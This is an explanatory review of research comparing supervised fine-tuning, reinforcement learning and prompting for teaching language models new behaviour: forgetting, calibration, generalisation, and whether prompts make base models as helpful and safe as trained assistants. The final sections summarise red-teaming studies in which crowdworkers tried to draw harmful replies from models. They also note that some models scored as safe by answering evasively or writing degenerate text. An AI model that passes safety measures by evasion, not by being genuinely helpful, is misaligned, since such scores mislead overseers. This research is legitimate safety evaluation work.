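Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model's output probabilities. Suppose the model responds to the damaged parcel by offering a refund 20% of the time, a replacement 50% and a voucher 30%, and only the voucher is unacceptable. With a right-or-wrong reward, the model only has to stop offering vouchers. The smallest change that does this keeps refunds and replacements in the same proportion, at 29% and 71%, and moves the model 0.36 nats from the original. If the staff's examples always offer a refund, supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards 100% refunds, which is 1.61 nats from the original. Both models always give an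 acceptable answer, but the supervised one has moved more than four times as far.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfect solution closest to the original model. They also tested whether a trained model's distance from the original predicts forgetting, measuring distance as the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one on the new task. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network, which they could train to completion many times, and 71% in their language models. In the small network, the divergence in the reverse direction predicted forgetting almost as well.

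They then worked out which set of correct labels was closest to the small network's original predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, they fine-tuned a model on answers from a second model trained with reinforcement learning, and the first model kept its old skills about as well as the second. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes mainly from the data the model learns from rather than the algorithm.

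Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two obvious ways: the model learns from its own answers, and it learns from bad answers as well as good ones. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a method that imitates only the model's own correct answers, and it behaved much like GRPO. Another method, which learned from both good and bad answers that the model hadn't produced itself, behaved much like ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that the source of the answers matters more than whether bad ones are included. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion across several tasks and model families, and rules out the KL penalty as the main reason for the difference. It suggests that collecting new answers from the model only at the start of each epoch may be enough.

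The support company could use this without running reinforcement learning. It could have its model write several answers to each of the 500 questions, let the staff pick the acceptable ones, and fine-tune on those. Training this way should preserve more of the model's other skills, but it can't teach an answer that the model never gives.

These results don't contradict the losses Ouyang and colleagues found. Shenfeld and colleagues compared two ways of learning a narrow task with a simple reward, while InstructGPT was trained to satisfy a learned reward on almost any request. The recent experiments also used fairly small models, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest ones.

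A company that fine-tunes a finished assistant risks weakening the skills the model gained in post-training. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuning such models on new material lowered their scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by about 8–15 points. The more post-training had improved a skill, the more that skill declined with further fine-tuning (a correlation of about 0.9), while skills from pretraining barely declined. The company's model could therefore learn the house style but become worse at following an instruction such as "answer in two sentences".

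### How many weights change

Reinforcement learning also appears to change far fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage of training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same through reinforcement learning or preference training such as DPO, compared with 6–15% through supervised fine-tuning. Repeating the training while updating only the weights that had changed the first time produced nearly the same model.

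The changes were spread across almost every weight matrix and had nearly full rank, so they looked nothing like a LoRA adapter. The number of unchanged weights depended less on the algorithm than on whether the training text resembled what the model already wrote:

| Method | Unchanged weights, text close to the model's own | Unchanged weights, other text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69–91% | 7% |
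| DPO | 81% | 7–8% |

The table combines different models, so it isn't a controlled experiment, but it fits the results on forgetting. Later studies found that rounding is much of the reason most weights appear unchanged after reinforcement learning, so the unchanged weights are unlikely to explain why it preserves old skills.

Models usually store or use their weights in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that a change is lost in rounding if it is smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, the limit is about 0.00008. Reinforcement learning typically takes steps of around 0.000003, so it would need about 26 steps in the same direction to change the rounded weight. Miahi and Belilovsky found that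 about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% looked unchanged afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning generally uses larger steps, so more of its changes survive rounding.

When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in the more precise 32-bit format, no unchanged weights remained and the model performed just as well. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also criticised Mukherjee and colleagues for ignoring any change below a fixed size, even though the gaps between bfloat16 numbers grow as the numbers get larger. Using a count that allows for this, Zhu and colleagues found that 36–92% of weights stayed the same through reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6–18.8% through supervised fine-tuning.

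Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. Training software often keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small changes can add up until they become visible. In five reinforcement learning runs from one model, with different data and algorithms, the visible changes tended to occur in the same places. In one weight matrix, an average of 58% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with 43% expected by chance. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that different reinforcement learning runs did not move the weights in a shared direction, whereas supervised fine-tuning runs did.

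How much a model's weights change is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. In Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34–58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for KL divergence. A prompt can even change a model's answers completely without changing any weights.

### Diversity and calibration

A base model asked the same question many times often gives quite different answers, and models that have been trained further usually vary less. One reason is that RLHF with a small $\beta$ strongly favours the highest-scoring answers.

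Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce the diversity of a model's outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two versions of a model, Think and Instruct, through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think lost most of its diversity during fine-tuning, while Instruct lost most of it during DPO. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO restored a little of what Think had lost. The breadth of the fine-tuning data may explain the difference.

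The models lost more diversity in meaning than in wording, so they were giving fewer distinct answers, not just repeating favourite phrases. The loss was also larger on easier tasks. After fine-tuning, Think kept 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 54% on harder geometry problems. This matters little when a problem has one good solution, but it matters more if the company asks for twenty ideas for a new returns policy and gets the same three in different forms.

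*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports similar losses in three model families. Post-training could make models cover fewer of the valid answers to a question and match a required distribution less closely. If 60% of a company's customers prefer refunds and 40% prefer replacements, a model simulating them should give both answers in those proportions, but a post-trained model may answer "refund" nearly every time.

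A related property is *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, unlike reinforcement learning, use an objective that encourages this on text like their training data. That objective, the cross-entropy loss, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies.

Suppose a model faces many questions that it can't tell apart, and on each it gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%. The first is right 70% of the time, so the model is calibrated. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average rewards are 0.7 and 0.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum multiplies the odds of the first answer by $e^{4}$, or about 55, which raises its probability to 99%. The model is now right more often because it almost always gives the better answer,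 but it gives that answer a probability of 99% when the answer is correct only 70% of the time.

This is true at the optimum, and a real training run may stop well short of it. The probability that a model gives an answer is different from the confidence it states. A developer could reward the model for stating "I am 70% sure" when that is accurate, even if it always gives the same answer.

### How training affects later prompts

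Companies usually still want to give a fine-tuned model instructions and examples in the prompt, but training can make these less effective. *Spectrum Tuning* found that post-training made models better at using examples to bring out what they already know, but worse at using them to override what they would otherwise expect. *TuCo* (2025) cites a similar earlier finding that instruction tuning made models better at learning new input-output pairings from a prompt, but worse at replacing a familiar association with a new one.

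This could matter for the support company when its policy changes. Suppose all 500 training answers allow returns for 30 days, and the prompt later gives a limit of 14 days. In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, training has raised the odds of the 30-day limit, so more evidence is needed in the prompt to change the model's answers to 14 days.

Sometimes fine-tuning hides a model's ability to learn from context without erasing it. *TuCo* describes experiments in which fine-tuned models recovered some of their in-context learning when researchers translated prompts into languages that were probably rare in the fine-tuning data. Translation could not have restored the ability if training had erased it.

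In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) used simplified attention models to analyse mathematically what happens when a model is fine-tuned to do a task without demonstrations, as a company might do to shorten its prompts. Updating all the attention matrices could damage the model's ability to learn from demonstrations, while updating only the value matrix preserved it. This makes sense because the query and key matrices, which select the earlier tokens to use, then stay unchanged.

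Lee, Sohn and Lee found that another possible solution, including few-shot prompts in the training, mainly helped the model learn from demonstrations of the task it was training on, and made it worse at learning other tasks from context. Their experiments on real data agreed with the theory's general predictions.

The choice of demonstrations for such training also affects how well a model later uses examples in its prompt. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested four open models on translation, database queries and converting sentences into a formal language. Models trained with randomly chosen demonstrations later gained little from relevant examples in their prompts. Models trained with demonstrations very similar to the question tended to copy answers from the prompt and did worse when it contained no close match. Mixing similar and dissimilar demonstrations avoided both problems. So if the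 company trains on its 500 pairs with other pairs in the context, those other pairs should include some that closely resemble the question and some that do not.

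## Which method generalises better from the same examples?

A model *generalises* when it handles cases that weren't in its examples. New cases of the same kind as the examples are *in-distribution*, and cases that differ from them systematically are *out-of-distribution*. For the support company, another complaint about a damaged parcel is in-distribution, while a complaint under a new returns policy is out-of-distribution. Studies that compare fine-tuning with in-context learning disagree about which generalises better, and much of the disagreement comes from how they set up the comparison.

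### What a fair comparison requires

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, pointed out that most earlier studies had used different models for the two methods. Researchers had prompted a large model such as GPT-3 and fine-tuned a much smaller one such as RoBERTa-large, which has 350 million parameters. If GPT-3 is more accurate on unusual cases, this may be due to its size rather than to in-context learning.

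A fair comparison also requires giving both methods the same examples and reasonable settings. Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, found that models with up to 7 billion parameters picked up implicit patterns far better from a prompt than from fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning used thousands of times more examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, object that Yin and colleagues fine-tuned for only one epoch. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, the best epoch came at a median of 7.5 for Llama-2 models and 37 for Llama-3 models. This objection leaves the earlier result in doubt but isn't decisive, because one pass through a very large dataset can update the weights as often as many passes through a small one.

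Finally, a fair comparison needs a score that means the same thing for both methods. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions usually does, but average loss on new text may not, because a long prompt or a weight update can make all text of a certain kind more probable, whether it is right or wrong.

### Reversals and other inferences from invented facts

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model can draw conclusions from facts it has been given. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented statements or put the statements in its context, then asked questions that the statements answered only indirectly. They scored each answer by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the correct option and to several wrong ones.

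One dataset came from Berglund and colleagues, who coined the term *reversal curse* for a failure of fine-tuned models. Its 3,600 training examples describe fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For the celebrities in the test, the training examples always gave the name before the description, and the model then had to choose the right name when given the description. Gemini answered almost every question correctly with the dataset in its context, but almost none after ordinary fine-tuning.

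The failure probably occurs because the fine-tuning loss only trains the model to predict the text in the order it was written. Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington makes the description more probable after the name, but doesn't train the model to produce the name when given the description. When the sentence is in the context, the model can attend from the question to the matching description, whose vectors already contain information about the name that precedes it.

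A score near zero is also worse than guessing, which would give 25% with one correct name and three wrong ones. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that it had learned to produce as completions, whatever the description. It presumably learned to do this from a second group of celebrities, who appeared in the training set in both orders. The test therefore measured a strong bias towards the wrong names as well as a failure to link the description to the right one.

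In-context learning had a smaller advantage when Lampinen and colleagues used nonsense words. The model learned a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples, and had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The unfamiliar words seem to be part of the reason, since in-context learning also did much worse on the celebrity dataset when they replaced the names with nonsense.

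Lampinen and colleagues also tested syllogisms. Given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to pick "All troff are yomp" from six possible conclusions. Fine-tuning did better than chance, but in-context learning did much better. They suggest that fine-tuning may have taught the model loose associations between the words. Such associations are enough for some syllogisms but fail for others, for example when "some" replaces "all".

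The largest test used a network of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real nouns, verbs and adjectives. The 2,200 training documents might state that gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals) and that abmes are rony (warm-blooded), leaving the model to infer that gruds are rony. In-context learning did better overall than fine-tuning, with clear gains on reversals and syllogisms. But fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals in this test, possibly because related facts support the same conclusion. If a model has learned that eagles have wings, it can associate them with birds without reversing "birds include eagles".

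Both methods did poorly on held-out categories, for which the training documents stated only the larger category each one belonged to. The model had to infer everything else from that fact, and having the documents in context helped very little.

The data in this test were not perfectly matched, because only an eighth of the documents went into the context. In-context learning therefore had fewer facts, but also less of the interference that Lampinen and colleagues had seen in long contexts, so the mismatch could have helped or hurt it. They also tested only one model family. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, in-context learning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

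### Fine-tuning on the model's own inferences

If a model can draw these conclusions from text in its context, a developer can have it write them down and then fine-tune it on them. Lampinen and colleagues asked a model to rephrase each training sentence and to write statements that follow from it. Given "Code K7 means a refund", it might write "The code for a refund is K7". They also put the full training set in the context and asked the model what a particular document implied when combined with the others. They then fine-tuned on the original data and the model's additions together.

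This *augmented fine-tuning* did about as well as in-context learning on the reversed celebrity facts, and in many cases better on the network of categories. The sentences the model writes add no new facts, because they all follow from the original documents. But ordinary training only makes the stated form of a fact more probable, and the added sentences turn other forms into training targets. The model does the reasoning before training, so it no longer needs the documents in its context to answer questions.

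Splitting the augmented documents into single sentences helped further. If a document states a fact twice in different words, the model can easily predict the second statement from the first, so the loss on the second is small and the model learns little from it. When the two statements are separate training examples, the model has to predict each from its weights alone. Without the added inferences, however, splitting sometimes made fine-tuning worse.

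The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning isn't entirely even, because the augmented version uses more computation and text. The instructions for single sentences also included sample reversals, which hinted at what the test would require. The instructions for combining documents asked more generally for all logical consequences, and they usually worked slightly better, so the hint can't explain the whole improvement. The support company would still have to think about which connections its customers' questions might need.

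### Learning a formal language

Ghosh and colleagues tested a different kind of learning and got a more favourable result for fine-tuning. They used *formal languages*, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules and have no meaning. In one, a grammar builds strings of digits from small blocks. One block is "3 1" or "1 2 3", another is "6 5" or "6 4 5", and higher-level rules determine the order of the blocks. The model sees strings from the language without instructions and has to learn what makes a string correct.

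Eighteen open base models, with between 0.5 and 13 billion parameters, received the same strings either as training data or as examples in the prompt. The fine-tuning results come from the best of 50 epochs, and the in-context learning results come from the best number of repetitions of the examples. Repeating the examples made in-context learning worse, because the copies took up space that new strings could have filled.

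Ghosh and colleagues introduced a *discriminative test* to compare the two methods. They altered correct strings to make incorrect ones, then checked whether the model gave the correct strings a lower loss. In the hardest version, they added, deleted or replaced a single token. The score is the AUC (area under the curve), which equals the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect string in which the correct one has the lower loss. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

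Suppose two methods produce these losses on two correct and two incorrect strings:

| Method | Loss on correct strings | Loss on incorrect strings | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 and 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 2.0 and 2.2 | 2.4 and 2.6 | 1 |

Method A has a much lower loss on correct strings, but in one of the four pairs its loss is lower on the incorrect string (1.1) than on the correct one (1.2). Method B has a higher loss on every string, but its loss is lower on the correct string in all four pairs, so it has learned the rules better.

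By this measure, fine-tuning was better for most models when the test strings came from the language they had learned, and its lead grew with more examples. With 512 training strings, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. In-context learning scores varied far more across models. With up to 32 examples, which fitted in every model's context, family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen. A few models, such as Mistral-7B, came close to their fine-tuned versions. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have longer contexts, stopped improving well before their context windows were full.

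In-context learning also depended more on which tokens made up the language. It did worst with tokens that were rare in the pretraining data, even though the grammar was the same. Ghosh and colleagues did not search widely for the best learning rates, but a better search could only have helped fine-tuning.

The next test used altered versions of the language, with one to five rules changed. The first change replaced "1 2 3" with "1 3 2". Fine-tuning and in-context learning performed about equally on these versions, and both did well only on the one with a single change.

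This tie is weak evidence about generalisation, because the new rules can't be inferred from the examples. A model that has learned the original language well should treat "1 3 2" as a mistake. The correct answers to Lampinen and colleagues' questions, by contrast, followed from what the model had read. Ghosh and colleagues still recommend in-context learning for out-of-distribution cases, arguing that it leaves the model's general abilities intact, but their test on altered languages didn't show such an advantage.

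### An earlier result on ordinary text

In 2023, Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuning could generalise as well as in-context learning or better. They used OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and gave both methods 16 examples of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The examples came from two datasets, RTE and MNLI.

The out-of-distribution test used sentence pairs that share most of their words. "The customer contacted the shop" has the same words as "The shop contacted the customer" but doesn't follow from it. A model that has only learned to look for shared words will get such pairs wrong.

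At 6.7 billion parameters, the fine-tuned models scored 12 percentage points higher on this test than the prompted ones when both used RTE examples, and 9 points higher when both used MNLI examples. At 30 billion parameters, the two methods scored about the same. Mosbach and colleagues chose these fine-tuned versions by their scores on ordinary examples. When they chose by scores on the difficult pairs instead, smaller models also did well, and 50 of those pairs were enough to identify a good version. The support company could likewise use a small set of unusual questions to choose a version of its model.

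Results varied widely between runs for both methods, and many of the OPT models learned little from a prompt. With MNLI examples in the prompt, only the largest model did well on the difficult pairs, and only in 4 of 10 runs. Fine-tuning therefore did better in this study partly because the models were poor at in-context learning. The study refuted the claim that fine-tuning always generalises worse, but it doesn't show how the two methods would compare on current models.

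### Equal accuracy with different biases

Two methods can get the same score on a test while making different mistakes. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B pairs of whole numbers below 100, each labelled "Baz" or "Rud". If we plot the pairs as points, a straight line separates the two labels. The model had to learn where the line was, using the same examples in the same order for fine-tuning and in-context learning. The researchers then tested it on all 10,000 possible pairs.

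The two methods had similar accuracy and improved at a similar speed, but in-context learning showed two clear biases. The model tended to give a new pair the same label as an earlier pair that shared one of its numbers. Its dividing line also tended towards the diagonal, as if the task were to say which number was larger. The line was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when it was at 60 degrees. Fine-tuned models also did better at some angles than others, but the diagonal affected them less.

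Suppose the support company uses the price of an item and the number of days since purchase to choose between a refund and a replacement. A model given examples in its prompt might tend to compare the two numbers, although no sensible policy would depend on that comparison. The company could miss this bias if it only checked overall accuracy.

The order of the examples mattered too. When the two labels strictly alternated in the prompt, the model ignored the numbers and always continued the alternation, even for pairs whose correct label was already in the prompt. More complicated patterns had little or no effect.

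Confavreux and colleagues also looked at the model's internal vectors. After fine-tuning, the vectors for different inputs collapsed into two groups by the middle layers, one for each label. With in-context learning, the vectors kept much more information about the individual numbers. LoRA reduced the collapse but did not prevent it. Discarding information that doesn't affect the label could make a model worse at a related task that needs it, which might explain some of fine-tuning's failures on new cases. But this evidence is only correlational, because Confavreux and colleagues didn't change the vectors to see whether generalisation changed.

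### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning using Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads both text and images. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the other task, the model had to follow a route through a city. It was trained to give compass directions such as "northeast" and tested on relative ones such as "slightly left".

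Both tasks had versions with images and versions with text alone. The table shows performance under the new rules, as the share of card problems solved and the share of correct navigation steps:

| Task | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
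| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rules in every case, though only by 3 or 4 points on the card task. Supervised fine-tuning always made it worse. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably happened because the model kept giving compass directions when the task called for relative ones, not because it could no longer work out directions.

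The rewards came from a program that checked the answers, not from people, so the study is not direct evidence about RLHF. With human feedback, the reward model must generalise too, because it has to judge answers unlike those people compared. The training material also differed between the two methods. In reinforcement learning, the model trained on its own attempts, received the checker's comments and could try again. Chu and colleagues found that allowing more attempts improved generalisation. They still needed supervised fine-tuning first to make the model's output format stable.

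Later work gives the result some support. Akata and colleagues trained models to predict the outputs of mathematical functions, again with rewards that a program could calculate, based on the size of the numerical error. They report some evidence that reinforcement learning led to more general in-context learning than supervised fine-tuning did.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) starts from the same gap in models that read images, but looks for its cause in the training data and proposes filtering the supervised fine-tuning data to narrow it. It also cites an earlier finding that supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can improve reasoning in relatively small models more than reinforcement learning does. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' results on forgetting, where the source of the answers mattered more than the algorithm. The contrast in the title of Chu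 and colleagues' paper is therefore too general, because supervised fine-tuning generalised badly on their data but can give a different result on other data.

### Why the results conflict

The studies differ mainly in how their test questions relate to the examples. Ghosh and colleagues mainly test models on further instances of a pattern that recurs in hundreds of strings, and fine-tuning directly makes that pattern more probable. Lampinen and colleagues' questions require the model to reverse or combine facts, which is easier when the facts and the question are both in the prompt. The results of augmented fine-tuning support this explanation, because adding the inferences to the training data removed most of fine-tuning's disadvantage. In Chu and colleagues' card task, the new rule is in the prompt, so success depends on whether the model still follows instructions that contradict its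 training.

Which method generalises better also depends on the number of examples. Lampinen and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment with an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. In-context learning was generally better with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning improved steadily. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern with formal languages, though the models and tasks were quite different.

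Results for in-context learning also depend heavily on the model. Gemini 1.5 Flash did well where its smaller version did not, and many OPT models learned almost nothing from their prompts. A newer or larger model isn't always better. Llama-3.1-8B was worse than Llama-2-7B at learning formal languages from a prompt, and several newer models did worse than Llama-3-8B on Confavreux and colleagues' number task.

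Most of these studies differ in task, model and training settings at once, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributes. Ghosh and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they also tested models on MNLI, the sentence dataset from the 2023 study. On MNLI, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on both the kinds of text used in training and new kinds, whereas the two methods had tied on altered formal languages. They suspect that MNLI had leaked into some models' pretraining data and that its text types are too similar for a real out-of-distribution test. If they are right, the 2023 result on difficult sentence pairs is less affected, because those pairs came from a separate dataset built to expose reliance on shared words.

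## Can a prompt make a base model as helpful and as safe as a trained assistant?

Most of the tasks in the comparisons of generalisation had one correct answer. An assistant also has to handle requests with many good answers, and some it should refuse. Five studies between 2021 and 2024 tested whether a prompt can get a base model to do this as well as training can. More recent experiments tend to start from post-trained models, so they can show what a prompt adds to training but can't test whether a prompt could replace it.

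### A prompt of fourteen conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested a prompt on base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, putting it before every request. Two of them wrote the prompt as 14 conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. They wrote it before they had any tests to fit it to, and none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing to help with something harmful.

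Each model continued 1,000 openings, half of them toxic, and an automatic detector scored the toxicity of the results. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. The prompt reduced toxicity, and after toxic openings the reduction was much greater in models with about 12 billion parameters or more.

The effect on truthfulness was smaller. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed so that larger models do worse. The prompt seemed to reverse that trend, but raised even the largest models' scores only slightly. Using questions from TruthfulQA as demonstrations helped far more. Askell and colleagues took this as a sign that the problem TruthfulQA measures is not especially difficult.

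They also wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse reply. The prompt helped models pick the better reply, and larger models benefited more. Harmlessness scores also improved, although the prompt contained no refusals. The latent-task view of in-context learning offers an explanation. A transcript with a polite and careful assistant is a familiar kind of document, and a model that recognises it can also predict how such an assistant would respond to a request for help with a crime.

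The prompt made small models worse at writing code but made those with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. Still, Askell and colleagues expected prompts to have significant limits as a way of making models safe. A model that imitates an honest assistant may write things that sound honest but aren't true of itself, such as implying that it can book a flight.

### Context distillation

A long prompt takes up context and computation on every request. Askell and colleagues introduced *context distillation* to avoid this. It trains a model to behave without a prompt as it behaved with one. Write $C$ for the prompt, $x$ for a piece of ordinary text and $w_0$ for the original weights, which stay fixed. The loss is

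$$L(w) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid C, x; w_0),\; p(\cdot \mid x; w)\big)$$

The original model receives the prompt and the text, while the new model receives only the text. Training then brings the new model's token probabilities closer to the original's.

Suppose the support company's prompt leads its model to offer a refund for the damaged parcel with probability 0.7, a replacement with 0.2 and a voucher with 0.1. Without the prompt, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the loss starts at 0.58 nats. It reaches zero only when the unprompted model matches the prompted probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning on a single staff answer offering a refund would instead push the probability of a refund towards 1.

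Fine-tuning a model on the text of the prompt would have a different result from putting the prompt in its context, because fine-tuning trains the model to produce text like the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list doesn't start by predicting 64, though it quickly picks up the counting pattern if the sequence continues.

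Context distillation reduced toxicity about as much as the prompt did. Hired raters who talked with both versions preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation loses a little of the prompt's effect. Raters also seemed to like a model less when its prompt contained one conversation instead of 14.

### Few-shot GPT-3 against InstructGPT

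In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues compared prompting with RLHF on GPT-3, which Askell and colleagues had not done with their own prompt. Labellers liked the RLHF models best, followed by the model fine-tuned on demonstrations, GPT-3 with a carefully written few-shot prompt, and plain GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter RLHF model, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to few-shot GPT-3 71% of the time.

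The Bradley–Terry model converts these percentages into gaps in quality as judged by raters. The 85% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 corresponds to a gap of 1.73, and the 71% preference for it over prompted GPT-3 corresponds to a gap of 0.90, so the prompt closed about half the gap between the two models. The prompt, which contained a few suitable demonstrations, also did about as well as fine-tuning on a million examples from the public FLAN or T0 collections, which didn't resemble what customers asked for.

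InstructGPT was also more accurate than GPT-3. It gave truthful and informative answers to questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark about twice as often. In tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarising, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The results for toxicity depended on the prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues instructed InstructGPT and GPT-3 to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Without that instruction, the two were about equally toxic. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. RLHF had mainly made the model better at doing what the prompt asked, which isn't surprising, since the contractors had put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data.

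The model fine-tuned on demonstrations was the least toxic in this test, but labellers also liked its output least and found that it followed poorly from the opening. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model was writing very short or degenerate text. A model can therefore get a low toxicity score because it writes little of substance.

### Prompted models under attack

All of these tests used fixed inputs. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) instead had 324 crowdworkers try to get harmful replies out of four types of Anthropic model in open-ended conversation, as reported in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The plain model had one sample conversation in its prompt to show the format, and the prompted model had the 14 conversations from 2021. The *rejection sampling* version generated 16 replies with the prompted model and kept the two that a preference model, trained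 on earlier attacks, rated least harmful. The fourth type was an RLHF model trained on scores from the same kind of preference model.

The prompt with 14 conversations did not protect the model significantly better than the prompt with one. This contradicted the earlier results on toxicity, and Ganguli and colleagues thought this might be because fixed openings are less adversarial than live attacks. In a live attack, a person who fails with one approach can try another in the next message.

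Rejection sampling was the hardest to attack at every size, though it tended to do this by giving evasive answers. RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and at 52 billion parameters they scored as well as rejection sampling. But this score came from the preference model, which the RLHF models had been trained to score highly on. The attackers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size. Judgements of success were also unreliable. When several people rated the same conversations, their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.55 at best when they only had to judge whether an attack had succeeded.

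The comparison also favoured training because the preference model learned from thousands of attacks, while the prompt contained no refusals. The study therefore shows that a prompt that shows generally good behaviour isn't enough against a determined attacker, but it doesn't show how well a prompt with refusals would do.

### Three demonstrations and a system prompt

Lin and colleagues tested such a prompt in 2023. They had found that tuning mostly changed words that convey style or caution, so they wrote three demonstrations in the style of a tuned assistant and called the method URIAL. Each answer opens by engaging with the question, usually gives a detailed numbered list, and ends with a friendly summary. In one demonstration, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The sample answer comforts the user, explains why torture would be wrong, and suggests a constructive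 alternative. The prompt also includes a *system prompt*, text the developer puts before the conversation, which instructs the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

These are the scores for versions of Llama-2-7B, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Version | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, question in a template | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Base model, plain demonstrations | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| Base model, demonstrations similar to the question | 3.98 | 2.17 |
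| Base model, URIAL with three demonstrations | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Base model, URIAL with eight demonstrations | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| Chat version, trained with RLHF | 4.10 | 5.00 |

Ordinary demonstrations made the model more helpful but barely safer. URIAL's large gain in safety must come from its system prompt, its demonstration of a sensitive request, or both. The version with eight demonstrations included a second one on safety, as well as examples of mathematics, coding, poetry and procedures, and scored slightly lower on everything except safety. Llama-2-70B scored 4.88 for safety with the system prompt and a single demonstration about renewable energy, so a larger model may need little more than the system prompt.

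URIAL beat some tuned models on helpfulness. The base version of Mistral-7B scored 4.57 with three demonstrations, compared with 4.36 for the version its developer had fine-tuned. Using three different demonstrations made almost no difference. But models prompted this way remained weak at coding and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues said such tasks may still need training.

The reliability of these numbers depends on the judges, which were OpenAI models. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness and four other qualities of answers to 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful requests. Human annotators accepted 94.1% of the GPT-4 explanations they checked, and their choices between pairs of answers agreed with the models' judgements 87.8% of the time. However, Lin and colleagues had modelled their demonstrations partly on ChatGPT's writing style, so OpenAI's models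 may have favoured that style.

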